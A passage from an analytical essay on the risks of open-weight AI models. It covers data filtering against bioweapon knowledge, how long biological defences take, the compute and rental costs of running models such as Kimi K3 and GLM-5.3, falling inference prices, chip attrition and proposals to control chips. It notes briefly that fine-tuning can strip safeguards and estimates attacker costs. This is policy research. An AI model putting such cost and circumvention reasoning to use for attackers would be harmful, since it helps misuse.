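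The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text left out of their original training. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. So an attacker would need a large collection of relevant material and some idea of what belongs in it, which a novice is unlikely to have.

Filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both supplied the information this way and trained the model further. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones. The researchers also measured knowledge with exam-style questions about related but harmless biology, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to practical help from a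 large model.

Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training set may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without the cut, probably because the remaining half still covered most of the same facts. Thorough filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers could use. The knowledge stays missing for as long as the model file exists, but this protects people only if other developers leave the same knowledge out of their models.

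### How long defences take

Even someone with perfect instructions can't use them without the materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Leading firms formed a consortium for this purpose in 2009, and the US government issued guidance in 2010, but in 2025 American law still did not require every supplier to screen. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA.

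The screening software can improve much faster than the rules. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening programs missed. Before publishing, the team and the programs' makers developed a fix, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Of the defenses in biology, this one is most like patching a browser, because once a company installs an update, it applies to every customer's orders.

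Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. That was a record, and it depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Manufacture and delivery take more time, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments can prepare for known threats in advance. The United States, for example, has stored enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

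Disease monitoring gives everyone else more time. The US began building a national system for testing sewage in September 2020 and had it running in many places within a year or two, although it tested for particular viruses and would have missed an unfamiliar one. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 20 days earlier has gone through five fewer doublings and is one thirty-second the size.

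Parry and colleagues' forecasts give a rough idea of how much risk a delay in building defences could add. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it. If the extra 0.4 percentage points came entirely from models already in circulation and stayed the same every year, the total added risk would be about 1.2% with defences that removed it after three years, and nearly 8% with defences that took twenty. On these assumptions, most of the harm from an irreversible release would come from the years before the defences were built. The forecasts are guesses about a hypothetical trial, however, and the calculation ignores any benefit from AI in developing vaccines.

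## Compute: what a released model needs to keep running

If defences against a pathogen take twenty years to build, an open model could help someone make the pathogen at any point in those years, provided people still have machines that can run the model. Chips eventually fail, and they are harder to copy than files. The amount of compute people need depends on what they want to do. One running copy of a model is enough to get advice on a laboratory procedure, but a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs many. Training a better model takes far more compute than running an existing one.

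### Running one copy

A model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in fast memory at once. The memory it needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has about 2.78 trillion weights. At four bits each, they would take 1.39 terabytes (TB). Moonshot stores some of them more precisely, so the file is about 1.56 TB, nearly 50 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card.

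Most of Kimi K3's weights belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 for any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. The chipmaker AMD (2026) showed that one copy fits on eight of its MI355X chips. The weights fill about two thirds of each chip's memory, and a million-token conversation would take another 5%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 chips, but this is for serving many users efficiently.

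GLM-5.3, the open model that did so well in the hacking tests, has about 743 billion weights. At eight bits per weight, it takes up about 756 gigabytes (GB), according to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a converted copy on Hugging Face. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide to running the model, says that the eight-bit version fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and that a version compressed mostly to four bits takes about 465 GB.

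IntuitionLabs (2026) cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for such a server, but people can rent one. Akash Network (2026), which sells computing time, gives a median price of $4.47 an hour for one H200 in August 2026. Eight would cost about $36 an hour, or $860 a day. That might deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group that makes money from break-ins could easily afford it.

A single copy can also run, slowly, without any AI chips. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that ran DeepSeek-R1 from 768 GB of ordinary memory. It generated six to eight tokens a second, about as fast as most people read. The four-bit version of GLM-5.3 would fit on the same machine. The computer would cost much more in 2026 because memory prices have risen several times over. Rules that restrict AI chips do not cover its parts.

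Most people will wait until something similar runs on a computer they already own. Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, which costs under $2,500, can run models that match the best models of six to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

For example, in Epoch AI's own table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with only 14 billion weights. But on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, GPT-4 is rated 1,275 and Phi 3 Medium 1,201, which implies that people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time.

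Home users will get abilities similar to Kimi K3's from a later, smaller model, because the Kimi K3 file itself will not shrink much. For example, NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists a model with 320 billion weights, and the hosting company Vultr describes it as better than GLM-5.2, which has more than twice as many. If developers stopped publishing new models, home users would have to wait for cheaper memory.

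*Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for the time between downloading a model and being able to use it. In an extended version of Commey's model, people gain effective access when they can run the released weights or find a substitute, whichever comes first. Someone who has only a gaming card can't run Kimi K3 at home even after its release, so he will probably find a substitute first. He could pay a hosting company to run it, but the company could then see his requests and refuse them.

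### Running many copies

Someone who runs a model privately also pays much more for each answer. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that Kimi K3 ran on 16 H200 chips at 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. When it handled 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total. At the August rental price, the 16 chips cost about $72 an hour, which gives these costs:

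| How the user runs Kimi K3 | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|
| 16 rented H200s, one request at a time | about $1,180 |
| 16 rented H200s, 54 requests at once | about $135 |
| Moonshot's own paid service | $15 |

The H200 does not support Kimi K3's four-bit format directly, so newer chips would narrow the gap. The user also thought the machine could handle more requests at once. But a provider with thousands of customers can nearly always keep its chips busier than one person can, so keeping requests secret costs extra.

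To run 1,000 requests at once on the same setup, an attacker would need about 300 chips, which would cost about $32,000 a day. Each request would get fewer than three tokens a second. Finding the chips might be harder than paying for them. The research company SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that when it looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the suppliers it asked had sold out.

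Scarce compute therefore limits the number of attacks much more than whether someone can attack at all. For software, this favours large companies, which can run thousands of copies of a model to check their code while a small gang runs a few. Scarce compute matters less for pathogen attacks, since one person who needs laboratory advice gains little from a thousand simultaneous conversations.

### How quickly prices fall

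Researchers agree that a given level of ability becomes cheaper over time, but their estimates of how fast vary widely. In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a fixed score on each of several tests fell by a median factor of 50 a year. The factor ranged from 9 to 900 depending on the test and the score.

The price of a token can be misleading, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They then estimated an equation of this form:

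log(cost) = a + b·(performance) + c·(time)

The coefficient c measures how the cost changes each year at a fixed level of performance. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price, and about half as steeply for all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

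*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the price of AI as a whole and finds that the price per token, adjusted for improvements in quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of the cheapest model at a given level of capability may have fallen faster, since that model can become much cheaper while most others stay expensive. Someone looking for a dangerous capability would presumably choose the cheapest model that worked.

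Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all, but the data for this part were poor. Token counts were available only for July and August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Luke Emberson and David Roodman used to estimate a thirteenfold annual fall in the cost of tasks. Zhu says the data cannot test that estimate, so the result is a reason to doubt the faster rates but does not contradict them.

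Suppose a task costs $1,000 today, as the working Firefox exploits did when Ament and colleagues repeated them with GLM-5.3. If each trend continued for three years, the same task would cost:

| Estimate | Yearly change | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, per token | divided by 50 | under 1 cent |
| Emberson and Roodman, per task | divided by 13 | about $0.46 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per test | divided by 5 to 10 | $1–8 |
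| Zhu, per token | 40% lower | about $220 |

The middle rows matter most to an attacker because they track the cost of completing a task with a well-chosen model. On those figures, an attack that only a well-funded group would repeat often in 2026 could cost no more than a few dollars in 2029. Mozilla would have fixed those particular flaws long before then, so the attacker would save money only on tasks that still worked.

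The faster trends probably won't continue for long, because a capability seems to become cheaper fastest while it is new. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of only 1.7 among those with the lowest. At the slower rate, the $1,000 task would still cost about $200 after three years.

The price declines also depend on new releases. Zhu found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper each year. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when developers introduced models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. The quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. If everyone stopped developing new models, the cost of running GLM-5.3 would depend mainly on the price of chips, memory and electricity.

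Meanwhile, the newest abilities are becoming more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Whoever has the most compute can therefore keep an advantage in the most advanced abilities while less advanced ones get cheaper, much as Pilz and colleagues' performance effect predicts.

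### Training a successor

Training a leading model from scratch is the use of AI most likely to depend on scarce hardware, but developers don't always start from scratch. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai made a much better hacking model by training the old one further.

Someone who downloads a base model can try the same thing. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for further training Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. Training a model of that size takes many more chips than running it, and most people who download it have neither the hardware nor the skill. But the most compute-intensive stage is already done, so a capable group needs much less compute to build a successor than it would without the weights.

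Training a model from scratch is also taking less compute. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. No outsider has confirmed this figure, and improvements may be harder to find after a developer's first attempt at a new design. If the whole field improved at that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 6,400 after three years and about 1,000 after five.

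Models may speed this up. Moonshot says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work on kernels, the small programs that make a chip do a model's arithmetic efficiently. In one of the company's tests, models rewrote kernels for chips made by Nvidia and by a rival manufacturer. An open model with this ability could also help people adapt it to new kinds of chip decades later, when its original software no longer works.

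### Why chips are scarce

Very few companies can make the hardware for large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that goes next to the chips. A war, an earthquake or an agreement between a few governments could therefore interrupt the supply of new AI chips, even though no one can stop people from copying a released model's files.

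The shortage of 2026 happened without such a disaster. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. AI companies wanted more compute than anyone had expected. Prices for some kinds of memory also rose to four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen, so some data centres delayed or cancelled orders, which made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and arranges some rentals, but its surveys cover more than 100 buyers and sellers.

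A rise of nearly 40% in five months is painful for a company that rents thousands of chips. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a task by two-thirds each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, they offset such a rise in less than four months. The shortage could last, however. Akash Network cites a forecast that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027.

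Electricity limits large users but hardly affects small ones. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, an eight-chip server draws about 17 kilowatts, as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws more than 200 megawatts. A company that needs that much power may have to build its own power station or wait years for a grid connection.

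Export controls have made chips scarcer for some countries. The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot used H200s in its tests of Kimi K3, without saying where they were, and also used the L20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sells in China. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in foreign data centres. The controls may well have delayed Kimi K3, but they did not prevent a Chinese company from training and releasing the world's largest open model.

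### If nobody made any more chips

If chip production stopped completely, people would be left with the chips they already have. So far, demand has kept old chips in use. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 customers renewed contracts for H100s at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some of the new contracts run until 2028. Owners used to expect chips to lose value quickly, and financial analysts criticised companies that spread the cost over six years.

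Operators publish little about how many chips fail permanently. The best public figures come from Meta, which recorded 419 stoppages during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 59% of them, or roughly 246, to problems with the H100s or their memory. That is equivalent to 1.5% of the chips in 54 days, or about 10% a year.

Many of these faults were probably temporary, and a chip that crashes may work again after a restart. The 10% is therefore better as a pessimistic estimate of how many chips die each year. If only a quarter of the faults were permanent, the rate would be 2.5%. The share of today's chips that would still work is then:

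| Chips lost each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The real figures could fall outside this range. Meta's chips were fairly new, and old electronics may fail more often as parts wear out. But Meta ran its chips almost constantly at full power. If nobody could buy replacements, owners would treat their chips more gently, take parts from broken servers and keep some in storage.

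Even at the pessimistic rate, many chips would remain to run individual copies. Of every million chips with as much memory as AMD's MI355X, about 350,000 would still work after ten years, enough for more than 40,000 copies of Kimi K3. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips of various kinds. But a company that needed 100,000 working chips in one place for training would have much more trouble assembling them, since other owners would want to keep theirs. A production stop would therefore affect training before it affected the use of existing models.

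Less advanced factories could also replace some of the lost chips. Many more companies can make older chips and ordinary memory, which would be enough to run a large model slowly or a small one at a useful speed. To make released models unusable by cutting off hardware, governments would have to suppress much of the ordinary computer industry.

### Controlling chips to control AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose plan Toner opposes, propose that governments treat advanced chips rather like the materials for nuclear weapons. Governments would license chip sales, track where the chips go and inspect their owners. Manufacturers could add features that let a chip confirm its location and stop working if smugglers move it. The controls target hostile states as well as terrorists, and would let legitimate companies keep developing AI.

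Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, would go much further. In 2025 they published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of more advanced AI. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at a typical 40% of its top speed, would need about five years to reach that limit.

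These numbers suit the agreement's purpose, which is to prevent new and more dangerous models, but they would do little about the models people already have. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so a server with eight H200s, enough to run GLM-5.3, has half the computing power at which a cluster must be registered. The agreement could stop someone from training a stronger successor but leave them free to run the old model for as long as their server worked.

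Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments could at least partly enforce nuclear non-proliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Developers know the basic techniques, other states can match the best models within months, and anyone can download open ones. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, but think the controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

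Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate. To enforce them, a government would eventually have to restrict open weights, license new models and perhaps limit where researchers can work. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective. Like Toner, they would rather strengthen defences, including those of hospitals and schools.

Their claim that there is no bottleneck is convincing for running models but much less so for training the best ones. In one respect, advanced chips are a narrower bottleneck than uranium, because more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium but only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. The better objection to calling chips a bottleneck is Toner's point that developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given capability.

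Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that a fixed limit on compute would keep working. This is consistent with Zhu's evidence that prices fall mainly when new models arrive, since a halt would also stop most new models. Restricting research would make the agreement far more intrusive, however, because inspectors can count large clusters more easily than they can detect research done on a laptop. Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, companies would keep improving their algorithms, so governments would have to control smaller and smaller numbers of chips to prevent the same capability from spreading.

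### How long scarcity can hold

Scarce compute already does little to stop people from running a single copy of a model like GLM-5.3. Anyone who can spend $36 an hour can run one, and people with a gaming card will probably be able to run something similar within a year or two if open developers keep publishing. A halt to new models would lengthen the wait for people with gaming cards, but anyone who can rent or buy a server could still run the existing model. If chip production stopped as well, enough hardware to run single copies would probably survive for at least twenty years.

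Scarcity limits the number of copies more, but not for long while the industry keeps growing. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a budget that pays for 100 copies this year would pay for 500 to 1,000 equally capable ones next year. Defenders would get the same discount, and the richest would still have many more copies than most attackers. If chip production stopped, the number of copies people could run would fall slowly as chips failed, and software defenders would have more time to catch up.

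Training a leading model from scratch is the one activity that governments could plausibly keep scarce, and they could do so for years. How long depends mostly on whether they also slow algorithmic progress. If efficiency keeps rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, a rule that now stops anyone with fewer than 100,000 chips from building a given model will, after five years, stop only those with fewer than about 1,000. If research stops too, the limit could last as long as the United States and China enforce it.
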